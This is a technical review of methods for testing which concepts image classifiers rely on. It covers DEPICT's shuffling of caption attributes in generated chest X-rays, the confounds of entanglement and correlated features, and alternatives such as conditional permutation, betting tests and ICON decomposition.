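A classifier that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays should respond to signs of disease in the lungs, but it could also respond to the patient's age, sex or build, which neural networks can estimate accurately from the same images. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, note that this can bias predictions when a condition is more common in some groups, as an enlarged heart is in older adults. Jabbour and colleagues used chest X-rays as a case study for DEPICT. They asked whether each of three pneumonia classifiers relied on one patient characteristic, rather than ranking concepts.

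### Three classifiers and their captions

The images came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Jabbour and colleagues used 242,479 frontal X-rays, 24,224 of them for testing. They recorded three yes-or-no concepts for each patient: age over 60, body mass index (BMI) over 30, and female sex. Each caption listed these before the report, as in "Age: 1, BMI: 0, Sex: 1, Findings:" followed by the radiologist's text. To shuffle age, they exchanged only the age digit between patients. They generated images with a version of Stable Diffusion that they had trained on these X-rays and captions, and they kept the whole report in the caption because it helped the model produce high-quality images.

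To make each classifier rely on its concept, they resampled the data so that the concept matched the diagnosis exactly. In the data for the age classifier, for example, the patients with pneumonia were the ones over 60. The test images must have had the same match, since a classifier that relied on sex could not otherwise have reached an AUROC of 1.00. All three classifiers were concept bottleneck models, with the patient characteristics and a list of radiological findings as their concepts. (The main text gives 17 concepts, but its own breakdown adds up to 16 and the supplement lists 15.)

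Besides the scores from the previous section, the table shows each classifier's AUROC on real images and how well a concept classifier detected the characteristic in those images. The scores after shuffling are averages over 25 shuffles.

| Classifier built to use | Real images | Generated images | After shuffling the concept | Detection of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
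| Age | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The classifiers lost at most 0.04 on generated images, so they passed the check for effective generation.

The main table may have some of the age and BMI results in the wrong rows. In the published supplement, Jabbour and colleagues give 0.89 and 0.85 for BMI and 0.98 and 0.96 for age, the reverse of the main table apart from a difference of 0.01. The detection scores fit the supplement better. If age matches the diagnosis exactly and is detectable with an AUROC of 0.98, a classifier that relies on age should score close to 0.98, and 0.89 would be surprisingly low. If the main table has the two names swapped, the drops of 0.27 and 0.26 are swapped too. If only the scores before shuffling are in the wrong rows, the drops are 0.15 for BMI and 0.37 for age. Both classifiers lose performance in either case.

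### Why the claim is only reliance "in some way"

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely on these concepts "in some way", and they keep the wording vague for two reasons. The first is that only three concepts had entries they could shuffle. The findings were scattered through the free text of the report, so they could not compare age with, for example, fluid in the lungs, or produce a full ranking.

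An incomplete list also limits what a negative result can show. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues, 2025) cites algorithms that learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the chest drain doctors insert after diagnosing it. Testing only for age, sex and body mass would not reveal this reliance on the drain.

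The second reason is that shuffling the patient characteristics changed how well the concept classifier detected other findings, including lung opacities (hazy or white areas) and lung lesions. A performance drop after shuffling age could therefore have two causes. The classifier being tested might estimate the patient's age from the image and use it directly. Alternatively, the generator might have learned that older patients have more opacities, and so add more of them when the caption includes "Age: 1". The shuffle would then reduce the performance of a classifier that used opacities and ignored age.

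Jabbour and colleagues count both routes as relying on age in some way. This is too broad. In the second case, the classifier would give an old and a young patient with identical lungs the same prediction, so the performance drop would be a false positive for age.

The concept classifier can't tell us how large the second effect was, because it was poor at detecting these findings in generated images even before the shuffle:

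| Test set | Lesions, real images | Lesions, generated | Opacities, real images | Opacities, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Age | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Sex | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Suppose a shuffle replaces a finding with an unrelated value in a share *s* of the images. If a detector has an AUROC of *A* beforehand and responds only to that finding, its AUROC falls by

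$$s\,(A - 0.5)$$

For lesions in the sex test set, *A* is 0.64. Even if the shuffle had replaced every lesion value at random, the AUROC would have fallen by only 0.14. Replacing a fifth of the values would lower it by about 0.03, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If the detector worked as well here as it did on real images, the AUROC would fall by 0.09.

A change in detection can also be a false alarm, because this concept classifier may predict opacities from the patient's age, as the COCO classifier may have predicted remote controls from televisions.

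A more direct check is to generate pairs of images from the same report, one with "Age: 1" and one with "Age: 0", and have radiologists look for findings that differ between them. The comparison does not depend on the concept classifier or on whether the generator followed the report.

### How entanglement creates a false drop

An entangled shuffle can produce a drop for a concept that the model ignores. For example, a test set might contain 100 X-rays. Fifty are from patients over 60 with pneumonia and a lung opacity. The other fifty are from younger patients with clear lungs and no pneumonia. The target model outputs "pneumonia" exactly when it detects an opacity, so it ignores age.

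Suppose that in 20 of the 100 images, the generator draws the lungs to match the age entry instead of the report. In the reference set, age and opacity always agree, so the lungs still match the report and the model's accuracy is 100%. After a shuffle, the new age entry disagrees with the patient's original lungs in about 10 of those 20 images. The generator adds or removes an opacity in these images, and the model gets them wrong. Accuracy falls to about 90%, a drop of about 10 points for age.

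The false drop depends on how closely age matched opacity before the shuffle. If they had agreed in only half of the patients, the generator would have spoiled about 10 images in the reference set too, so accuracy would have been 90% before and after the shuffle, with no drop. If they had agreed in three quarters of the patients, the drop would have been 5 points. Entanglement is therefore most misleading when the shuffled concept correlates closely with what the model uses, as it could in Jabbour and colleagues' resampled data.

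Subtracting 10 points from every drop for age would not correct for the 20 images, as the table shows. All three models classify the same images and get every one right before the shuffle.

| Model outputs "pneumonia" for | Drop after a clean shuffle of age | Drop after the entangled shuffle | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opacity | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An opacity in a patient over 60 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
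| A patient over 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The false part of the performance drop depends on how much the model uses opacities. The analyst would have to know this already to subtract the right amount, but in the X-ray study opacities had no entry of their own to shuffle. The analyst would also need the number of spoiled images, which would have to come from a concept classifier that detected opacities badly.

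Still, entanglement is unlikely to explain the result for sex. A classifier that ignored sex would have needed to reach an AUROC of 1.00 on generated images from the findings alone, but the concept classifier's best score for any reported finding in those images was 0.87. By the formula above, the generator would also have had to replace the findings in 94% of the images to lower the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.53. The classifier much more likely used the patient's sex, or the anatomy that reveals it. The argument is weaker for the other two classifiers, especially the one that scored only 0.85 on generated images, because a combination of findings could plausibly do as well.

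### Unrequested changes in other generated X-rays

Other work on generated X-rays suggests that a spoiled share of 20% is plausible. Kumar and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on MIMIC-CXR, then edited existing X-rays by changing their captions. When they asked for no enlarged heart, the generator also removed the patient's pacemaker but left other devices in place. The training captions used only the general term "support devices", so the generator must have learned the link between enlarged hearts and pacemakers from the images.

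In another example, changing the patient's age altered the fluid around the lungs. The new caption did not specify any disease, so it did not constrain how the generator drew the older patient's lungs. DEPICT's captions keep the full report, which should limit such changes. Kumar and colleagues also present these as individual examples and don't report how often such changes occurred.

Cooke and colleagues did count the changes made by their system, RoentMod, which uses another version of Stable Diffusion trained on MIMIC-CXR to add a finding to a real X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited images without seeing the prompts. When the prompt was for fluid in the lungs, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, which makes medical sense because heart disease often causes both. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of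 the other findings. The readers had no unedited X-rays for comparison, so we don't know how often they would have reported an enlarged heart without the edits.

The same work shows that an effect on a classifier can be hard to interpret. Cooke and colleagues added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the edited images. In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for all the others, which the researchers take as evidence of shortcuts. But some of these changes could be correct responses, because the generator had enlarged some hearts when it was meant to add only a different finding. The researchers ran a fairer test on a classifier they trained themselves, comparing its predictions with how often the readers had seen the findings together.

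Analysts using DEPICT could also ask radiologists to read a sample of shuffled images, to avoid relying on a weak concept classifier. However, Cooke and colleagues warn that generated X-rays may contain changes too subtle for people to see. Radiologists would miss these changes, but a classifier might still respond to them.

Part of the problem comes from how diffusion models follow their instructions. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, study a standard technique that makes images fit the requested attributes more closely. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the attributes *c* and once without them (∅), and combines the predictions:

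$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

A weight ω above 1 exaggerates the attributes' effect. Because the same weight applies to all of them, changing a patient's sex can also make race or disease more pronounced. On MIMIC-CXR images, the guidance raised the AUROC by 10.7 points over unguided generation for attributes that should have stayed the same. Giving the changed and unchanged attributes separate weights reduced that increase to 0.6 points, while the AUROC for sex still rose by 7.6 points.

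This kind of exaggeration harms DEPICT less than the figure of 10.7 suggests. If the analyst uses the same guidance for both sets, the reference images are exaggerated too, so much of the effect should cancel out. The remedy would be hard to apply to Jabbour and colleagues' captions, because it needs a separate input for each attribute and a radiologist's report mixes many attributes together.

### What the remaining AUROC of 0.70 could mean

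After the researchers shuffled BMI, the BMI classifier still had an AUROC of 0.70. A clean shuffle should have lowered the AUROC of a classifier that used only BMI to about 0.5.

The classifier may have used other information. Its task was to detect pneumonia, and the rest of the caption still described the patient's lungs. If the classifier combined BMI with real signs of pneumonia, it should have stayed above chance after the shuffle.

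The generator may also have left patients unchanged when their reports mentioned the original value, a problem Jabbour and colleagues warn about. A caption might list "BMI: 0" and then describe an obese patient a few lines later. Indirect clues could have the same effect, as when a report mentions an elderly patient's worn spine after the age entry has changed. In the resampled data, any remaining trace of the original value also helped to predict the diagnosis.

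If the BMI classifier had used only BMI, about 43% of the shuffled images would have had to retain the patient's original BMI to produce an AUROC of 0.70. The same calculation gives 26% for age and 6% for sex. If the concept classifier could no longer detect the patients' original BMI in the shuffled images, the target model was probably using other information.

Shorter captions would reduce the conflict. Kumar and colleagues used a template with the patient's age, race and sex followed by a list of findings. Each entry could be shuffled separately, which would also allow a fuller ranking. However, the generator would lose the detail of the full report.

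Failed edits make the drop too small, while entangled findings can make it too large. Both could have affected the same images, so the drop of 0.27 for BMI is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the classifier's direct reliance on BMI.

### Missing controls

Jabbour and colleagues built the reliance into all three classifiers, so the study tests whether DEPICT can detect strong reliance that is known to be there. DEPICT detected it in all three. Measuring how often DEPICT reports reliance that isn't there would also require testing concepts that a classifier does not use. Jabbour and colleagues tested such concepts with the COCO photographs, where the other objects had low importance, but for the X-rays they report only the result for each classifier's own concept.

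A further test could shuffle age for the sex classifier, but it might not reveal entanglement. In that classifier's data, sex matched the diagnosis, and age may have been only weakly related to it. When that relation is weak, entanglement produces little or no false drop, as the worked example shows.

A harder test would use the data in which age matches the diagnosis and set the weight of the age prediction in the bottleneck to zero, so that the classifier can't use that prediction. If shuffling age still lowered performance, the effect would have to come through the other concept predictions.

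The bottleneck would also let Jabbour and colleagues separate the direct and indirect effects in the original classifier. They could take the age prediction from each shuffled image and all the other predictions from its reference image, then run only the final stage. The drop in performance would then measure the effect of the age prediction alone. Doing the reverse would measure the effect of changes in the other predictions. They report neither these tests nor a comparison with the bottleneck weights for the X-ray classifiers. An analyst with an ordinary black-box classifier could not separate the effects this way.

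A classifier trained on ordinary hospital data would be harder to test than these three. Age would not match the diagnosis exactly, so the classifier would rely on it less, and shuffling it would reduce performance less. A real drop of 0.02 or 0.03 could then be about as large as a false one caused by changes in the lungs.

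## Correlated concepts: hidden reliance, unrealistic images and other ways to shuffle

Even a shuffle that changes only the intended concept can give misleading results when concepts are correlated. If a model relies on only one of two correlated features, shuffling will identify which, as Jabbour and colleagues claim, but many trained models use both.

### When shuffling identifies the right concept

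In the first example, for instance, lamps predicted the label as well as chairs did, but shuffling lamps changed none of the chair model's answers. The drop in performance would be zero even if lamps and chairs always appeared together.

Training gives a model little reason to ignore one of two concepts that nearly always agree. If they agree in every training image, the data don't even determine how the model should combine them. Suppose a test set contains 50 homes, each with a couch and a television, and 50 other scenes with neither. Exactly four rules based on these two objects classify every image correctly:

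| Model outputs "home" for | Drop, couches shuffled | Drop, televisions shuffled | Drop, both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couch | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A television | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A couch and a television | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A couch or a television | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The rules differ only for images that contain one object without the other, and the original data has no such images. The drop for couches could be 0, 25 or 50 points depending on which rule the model learned, and retraining the model could change the drop.

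### Redundant concepts can hide each other

A model can depend entirely on a group of concepts without showing a drop for any one of them. Suppose every home contains a couch, a television and a bed, and the other scenes contain none of these. The target model uses only these three concepts and outputs "home" when at least two are present. After the couches are shuffled, every home still has a television and a bed, and every other scene has at most a couch, so accuracy stays at 100%. The same happens with televisions and with beds, so all three drops are zero.

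Joint permutation exposes this reliance. The analyst shuffles all three concepts with the same reordering, so each image receives its couch, television and bed entries from one other image. Half of the images now have the wrong set, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

The problem is less extreme when the concepts agree less closely. The last column of the table assumes that each object matches the label in 90% of the images, with independent errors. The model's accuracy is then 97% before any shuffle.

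| Concepts shuffled | Drop if the three always agree | Drop if each matches the label 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 7 |
| Two together | 50 | 40 |
| All three together | 50 | 47 |

In the last column, the three single drops add up to about 22 points, less than half of the joint drop. The analyst also has to reorder the whole group in the same way. If the three concepts always agree and the analyst shuffles couches and televisions separately, both are wrong in only a quarter of the images, and the drop is 25 points instead of 50.

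Measuring AUROC instead of accuracy would not necessarily help. If the model's score is the number of these objects in the image, shuffling couches changes the score of half the images. But homes still score 2 or 3 and other scenes score 0 or 1, so the AUROC stays at 1. Also recording how much the scores changed would reveal the model's reliance on couches.

A joint drop shows that the model uses something in the group, but not which concept. It also can't be calculated from the single drops. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points this out for linear models. Suppose a well-fitted linear model gives two standardised features a weight of 1 each. Shuffling either one raises the squared error by 2. Shuffling both together raises it by 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9, but by only 0.4 if it is −0.9, because their contributions then mostly cancel out.

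Fifteen concepts form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. At 25 shuffles of 10,000 images for each combination, DEPICT would need about 26 million images to test every pair and 114 million to test every group of three. A more practical approach is to use the concept labels to find strongly correlated groups and shuffle only those. In a concept bottleneck model, each shuffle requires rerunning only the final stage, so an analyst can test many more groups.

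Redundancy may have contributed to the small drops for DEPICT's ordinary scene classifiers, which could recognise a home from many different objects. Jabbour and colleagues shuffled one concept at a time, so their results can't confirm this.

### Combinations the model never saw in training

Shuffling one of two correlated concepts also produces unusual combinations. If two concepts each appear in half of the images and agree in 90% of them, shuffling one raises the share of images in which they disagree from 10% to 50%. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model then has to extrapolate, which means predicting for cases unlike any in its training data.

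Hooker and Mentch tested the effect with simulated data. They calculated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, each between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the others had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent in one version, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 in another. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by shuffling them.

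All three types of model gave the ranking that the weights imply when the features were independent. When the first two features were correlated, the linear models still gave that ranking, but in the forests and neural networks those two ranked above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

More data only partly corrected the inflated ranks. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch gave the two correlated features weights of 0.8, which should put them at an average rank of 4, counting up from the least important feature. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. In larger data sets, the inflation disappeared when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong the ranks came down without ever falling below 5.

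A simpler example shows why forests have this problem. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases with two features that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was the first feature plus noise, so the second had no effect on it. A decision tree divides the cases into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. Almost no training case had a high first value and a low second value, so a box covering that corner has to extend to cases where both values are high or both are low. If it extends to the low ones, the tree predicts a low outcome despite the high first value. The forest's predictions therefore depend on the second feature in that corner, and shuffling moves many cases there.

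The neural networks' predictions, by contrast, varied much more from one trained network to another away from the training data. Hooker and Mentch suggest that these fluctuations increase the apparent importance of the features.

However, flexible models don't always extrapolate badly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times. Shuffling again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair in random forests, but not in neural networks. The networks explained about 99% of the variance, compared with 85% for the forests, and their squared error was close to the minimum possible given the noise. The networks had probably learned something close to the true sum, which also works for unusual combinations of features.

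The same researchers found a much larger distortion in a regression model of Boston house prices. The model used 13 features and the products of pairs of features, and explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. If the features were uncorrelated, shuffling one would raise the squared error by at most about twice the variance of the prices, which was about 84. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to more realistic values, the error rose by only 0.72.

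DEPICT's check for effective generation does not cover this problem, because it compares photographs with images generated from the original captions, and both sets contain ordinary combinations of objects. A classifier could pass the check and still make erratic predictions for a bed beside a surfboard. An analyst could divide the shuffled images by whether their combination of concepts occurs in the original captions, and measure the drop separately in each group. If nearly all of the drop came from combinations absent from the captions, it would be weak evidence of how the model works on ordinary images.

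One reply to Hooker and Mentch is that a model's behaviour on unusual inputs is still a fact about the model. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) make the related argument that an importance measure can be expected only to interpret the fitted model accurately, even if that model is poor. They also point out that people may later control two correlated variables more independently, which would break the correlation. But they still want measures to avoid extrapolation.

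The reply is sound for the narrow claim that the model's output depends on a concept in some way. If a clean shuffle of televisions changes the answers, the model must respond to televisions for at least some inputs. This matters if the classifier will be used where concepts occur in different combinations, such as at another hospital. But the size of the drop does not show how much televisions contribute to the model's performance on images like those in the test set. The forest in the two-feature example hardly needed the second feature for ordinary cases, yet shuffling made it look important.

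### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation avoids most of the unusual combinations by shuffling a concept only among images that are alike in the other concepts. To test couches, for example, the analyst shuffles them among the images with a television and, separately, among the images without one. Hooker and Mentch credit the idea to Strobl and colleagues, who proposed it in 2008.

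This changes the question from whether the model uses couches to how much it gains from information about couches that the other concepts don't provide. When televisions appear in almost the same images as couches, there is little such information. The table again uses the model that outputs "home" when an image contains a couch, and couches appear in all 50 homes and none of the other scenes. It also shows what happens if a developer deletes the couch data and trains a new model, which can use televisions instead.

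| Images in which television and couch agree | Drop, ordinary shuffle of couches | Drop, conditional shuffle of couches | Drop after retraining without couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 of 100 | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| 98 of 100 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 of 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the conditional shuffle come from a short calculation. With 90% agreement, 45 of the 50 images with a television also have a couch. After the shuffle, each of these 50 images has a 90% chance of containing a couch, so the model gets about 4.5 of the homes and 4.5 of the other scenes wrong. The images without a television add another 9 errors, for a total of 18. In general, if the two concepts agree in a share *q* of the images, the drop is

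$$2q(1-q)$$

The target model is the same in every row and uses only couches. An analyst who saw a conditional drop of zero in the last row could wrongly conclude that the model ignored couches. Shuffling televisions would give a drop of zero under either method, so neither would wrongly suggest that the model uses televisions in this example.

Hooker and Mentch prove a similar result for linear models, where a feature's conditional importance is proportional to the variance that remains once the other features are known. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the importance of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. They treat 0.033 as the correct answer, which it is for the feature's unique information. But the feature's weight is still 1, and an ordinary shuffle of the true formula would give 0.167 at both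 correlations.

Researchers disagree about whether extrapolating is worse than underestimating a correlated feature. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional measures as one of several alternatives to ordinary shuffling, while Zhu and Apley consider the two errors equally serious. The choice depends on the purpose. If a hospital wants to know whether a classifier uses a patient's sex at all, a method that gives sex zero importance because other concepts reveal it is unsuitable. A conditional measure suits a developer who wants to know whether a costly concept detector adds anything to the others.

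Conditional permutation is also difficult with a long concept list. Fourteen other yes-or-no concepts have 16,384 possible combinations, more than the 10,000 images in DEPICT's COCO test set. Many images would have no exact match and so would keep their original value, making the drop too small. An analyst could match images only on the concepts most strongly correlated with the one being tested, or fit a model that predicts that concept from the others.

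### What retraining tests

Retraining also avoids unusual combinations, because the new model makes predictions only for ordinary cases. In the table, the drop after retraining is about half the conditional drop when televisions and couches are strongly correlated. Hooker and Mentch derive the same factor of two for linear models. They also describe a version that shuffles the feature in the training data and fits a new model to the result. This keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

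They used this version to study predictions of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and tested the original forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled values. Other features, such as the season, presumably supplied much of the same information.

The second result shows that a forest can predict rentals about as well without the temperature column. As with the chairs and lamps, it does not show whether the original model used that column. Retraining therefore tests the data and the training method more than the original model.

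Retraining is also hard for image classifiers. Removing couches from the training data would mean editing every photograph that contains one, and the new network might recognise homes from the cushions left behind. Retraining only the final stage of a concept bottleneck model is much easier, because the developer can delete the couch column.

### Small steps and realistic replacements

Zhu and Apley's measure, published in December 2025, is designed to avoid extrapolation without underestimating correlated features. It changes the feature by a small amount, rather than giving a case an unrelated value, and records how the prediction changes. It adds up these local effects along paths that stay close to the data. Each path gives a curve of predictions against the feature, and the importance is essentially the variance across these curves.

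For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with standardised features, the importance of the first feature is $\beta_1^2$, however strongly the two features are correlated. In Zhu and Apley's tests, their measure's rankings agreed closely with those from ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolated reliably. When the model extrapolated poorly, their measure agreed better with reasonable definitions of the true importance. It also takes much less computation than many existing measures.

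The measure describes how the fitted model responds to a feature, so it reflects how the model uses that feature. But it measures changes in predictions rather than a loss of performance. It also works best for features that can change gradually, such as age in years or the score of a soft bottleneck. A couch is either present or absent, so the only possible change is a full switch, which can again produce an unusual combination.

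Borgonovo and colleagues take the conditional approach. They replace each value with a new one that fits the rest of the row:

1. Convert every column to a bell-shaped scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the column being tested from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows.
4. Add each shuffled error to the row's own prediction.
5. Convert the results back to the original scale.

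In the housing data, for example, a house keeps the part of its tax rate that its other features predict, and only the rest comes from another house. If the correlations have a form known as a Gaussian copula, the new rows follow the same distribution as the original ones. The researchers also tested a version with knockoffs, which are artificial columns that imitate the original ones and their correlations.

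In the ten-feature simulation, both versions came close to the expected conditional values for linear models and neural networks, and varied more for forests. On the house prices, they disagreed about the land zoned for large lots. The first version gave 0.72 and the knockoffs gave 54, compared with 220 from the ordinary shuffle. Both versions aim at the same quantity, so a difference this large suggests that at least one was unreliable for these data. Yes-or-no concepts are also difficult to handle, because a column with only two values can't be converted to a bell-shaped scale without splitting ties arbitrarily.

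### Testing concepts by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a classifier's output is statistically related to a concept, with a limit on the rate of false positives. They start with a hidden layer and a direction for each concept. An image's position along the direction, $Z_j$, measures how much of concept *j* it contains. With $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's score for a class and $Z_{-j}$ for the amounts of all the other concepts, they define two null hypotheses:

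$$H^{\text{global}}_j:\ \hat{Y} \perp Z_j \qquad\qquad H^{\text{conditional}}_j:\ \hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Rejecting the global hypothesis means the score and the concept are related. Rejecting the conditional hypothesis means the concept provides information about the score that the other concepts don't. For example, scores for "dog" might be related to sticks overall, but not once we account for tails and paws.

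The global test takes two images at a time and swaps their concept amounts while keeping their scores. If scores and concept amounts are independent, the swapped pairs should look statistically like the real ones. An imaginary gambler bets that they will look different. The gambler starts with a wealth of $K_0 = 1$, which changes after each round:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the fraction of the wealth at stake and $\kappa_t$, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the test rejects the hypothesis at that point. Stronger relationships usually take fewer rounds to detect, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects. With 20 concepts, a correction for multiple tests raises the threshold to 400 for the first concept, 200 for the second and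 so on.

The conditional test is similar, but it replaces the concept amount with one drawn from images with similar amounts of the other concepts. Both tests use only the classifier's existing scores, whereas permutation importance feeds shuffled values into the model and records its new outputs.

This difference matters for claims about reliance. Teneggi and Sulam point out that a linear classifier's score can be related to a concept even if its weights are perpendicular to the concept direction. Moving an image along that direction would not change the score, so shuffling along it would give a drop of zero. The global test could still reject its null hypothesis, because other information in the layer is correlated with the concept.

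The global hypothesis therefore concerns whether the output is associated with the concept, not whether the model uses it. The conditional test removes associations that the listed concepts explain, but an unlisted concept can still cause a rejection. The test also shares the weakness of conditional permutation. If the amounts of couch and television were always equal, neither concept would add information beyond the other, and the test should not reject the hypothesis for either.

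In Teneggi and Sulam's simulations with known relationships, the global test stayed within its 5% limit for false positives and rejected sooner as the relationship grew stronger. The conditional test worked only with a suitable way of comparing the data. With a linear comparison, it never rejected, however strong the relationship was, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that the model ignores a concept.

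*Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the conference version of the work, ran the tests on eight vision-language models, which process both images and text. For a set of animal photographs, it counted the ten highest-ranked concepts for each animal as important and compared them with human labels. It measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that are selected. It compared the tests with an alternative, a linear model fitted to the concepts.

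| Method | F1 against human labels | Agreement of rankings between models |
|---|---|---|
| Global test | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Conditional test | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Linear concept model | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The tests did better than the linear model on both measures. But the human labels record which properties an animal has, such as a tiger's stripes, so the F1 scores don't show whether a model uses stripes to recognise tigers. Agreement between models doesn't show this either, because they could all have the same associations.

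Teneggi and Sulam also test single images. They take new hidden-layer activations that share certain concept amounts with the image, and compare the classifier's scores when those amounts include the tested concept and when they don't. Fishing might be unimportant for springer spaniels in general, but it mattered for one photograph of a springer spaniel in water. On bird photographs, the F1 score was 0.93, but that experiment used human labels as the concept amounts, so the result does not include errors in detecting the concepts. This version does run the classifier on new activations, but they come from a distribution in which other properties vary along with the concept, so a change in the score still can't be attributed to the concept alone.

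### How much of a layer each concept explains

ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, measures how much of the variation in a network layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct answer. Accounting for these mattered in the earlier skin-cancer example, where a standard detector attributed importance to a microscope artifact that the classifier had never seen in training, while ICON attributed almost none.

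The method first finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of activations that vary together as much as possible. It removes what they explain and repeats the search on the remainder. For each combination of activations, it then adds the original concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. With $I_k$ for the share of the layer's variance credited to concept *k*, and the correct answer counted as one of the concepts, the shares satisfy

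$$\sum_k I_k + \sigma^2 = 1$$

where σ² is the share that nothing on the list explains. A large σ² can mean that the list omits a concept or that the layer stores a listed one in a way that a linear method can't detect.

The order in which concepts enter the regression reduces false positives for concepts that are merely correlated with a more important one, but it can also hide reliance. If couches, televisions and beds always occurred together, whichever entered first would receive all the credit, even if the model used the three equally. The weights in each combination show which concepts overlap, so an analyst should check them before dismissing a concept with a low share.

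Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images, where they could calculate how much of the variance in each layer each concept caused. They trained 90 networks and scored the error from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

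ICON was clearly better in the two hidden layers but had no advantage at the output. The experiments support it as a measure of what a representation contains, but they didn't test how well it predicts a loss of performance.

In the skin-cancer experiments, Rane and colleagues trained ten classifiers with the microscope artifact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. When they examined all ten on the same test images, the artifact's share of the importance assigned at the output to the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43%. They also measured how much accuracy each classifier lost on its own test data when the artifact was absent. This loss rose from 0.2 percentage points for the classifier trained with 10% to 7.0 points for the one trained with 90%. Both figures increased with reliance, but a share of 43% does not mean that the artifact accounted for 43% of the accuracy.

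In another test, they added a timestamp that none of the classifiers had seen in training, but only to images with the microscope artifact. As the correlation between timestamp and artifact rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the timestamp's share stayed below 1% with ICON. One method based on concept directions gave about 9%, and another varied between 0.5% and 11%.

A concept's presence in an early layer is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. The microscope artifact remained prominent up to the output in a classifier that relied on it, but faded after the early layers in one trained on images without it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers. Even at the output, ICON only measures how closely the score follows a concept, because it doesn't change the concept and rerun the model.

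The researchers used other tests to check ICON's results on brain scans. One network classified people as binge drinkers or not with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed more of its output to sex than to any other concept. The researchers then trained a new network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, and its accuracy was only 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This result alone shows only that drinking was hard to predict from the original data without using sex, but together with ICON's result, it makes it most likely that the first network relied on sex.

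Another network estimated people's ages from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's output to actual age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The 77% is close to the network's R² of 0.75, so it mostly reflects how accurate the estimates were.

A simpler method ranked employment status and sex highest after age. Rane and colleagues tested sex and five other concepts by choosing new groups of people in which the concept was no longer related to age. The network's error did not change significantly for any of the six. They could not build such a group for employment status, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people. They also tested whether the network's estimates were still related to each of eight concepts, given age and the other seven. They found a remaining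 relationship for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. Each explained less than half a percent of the variation.
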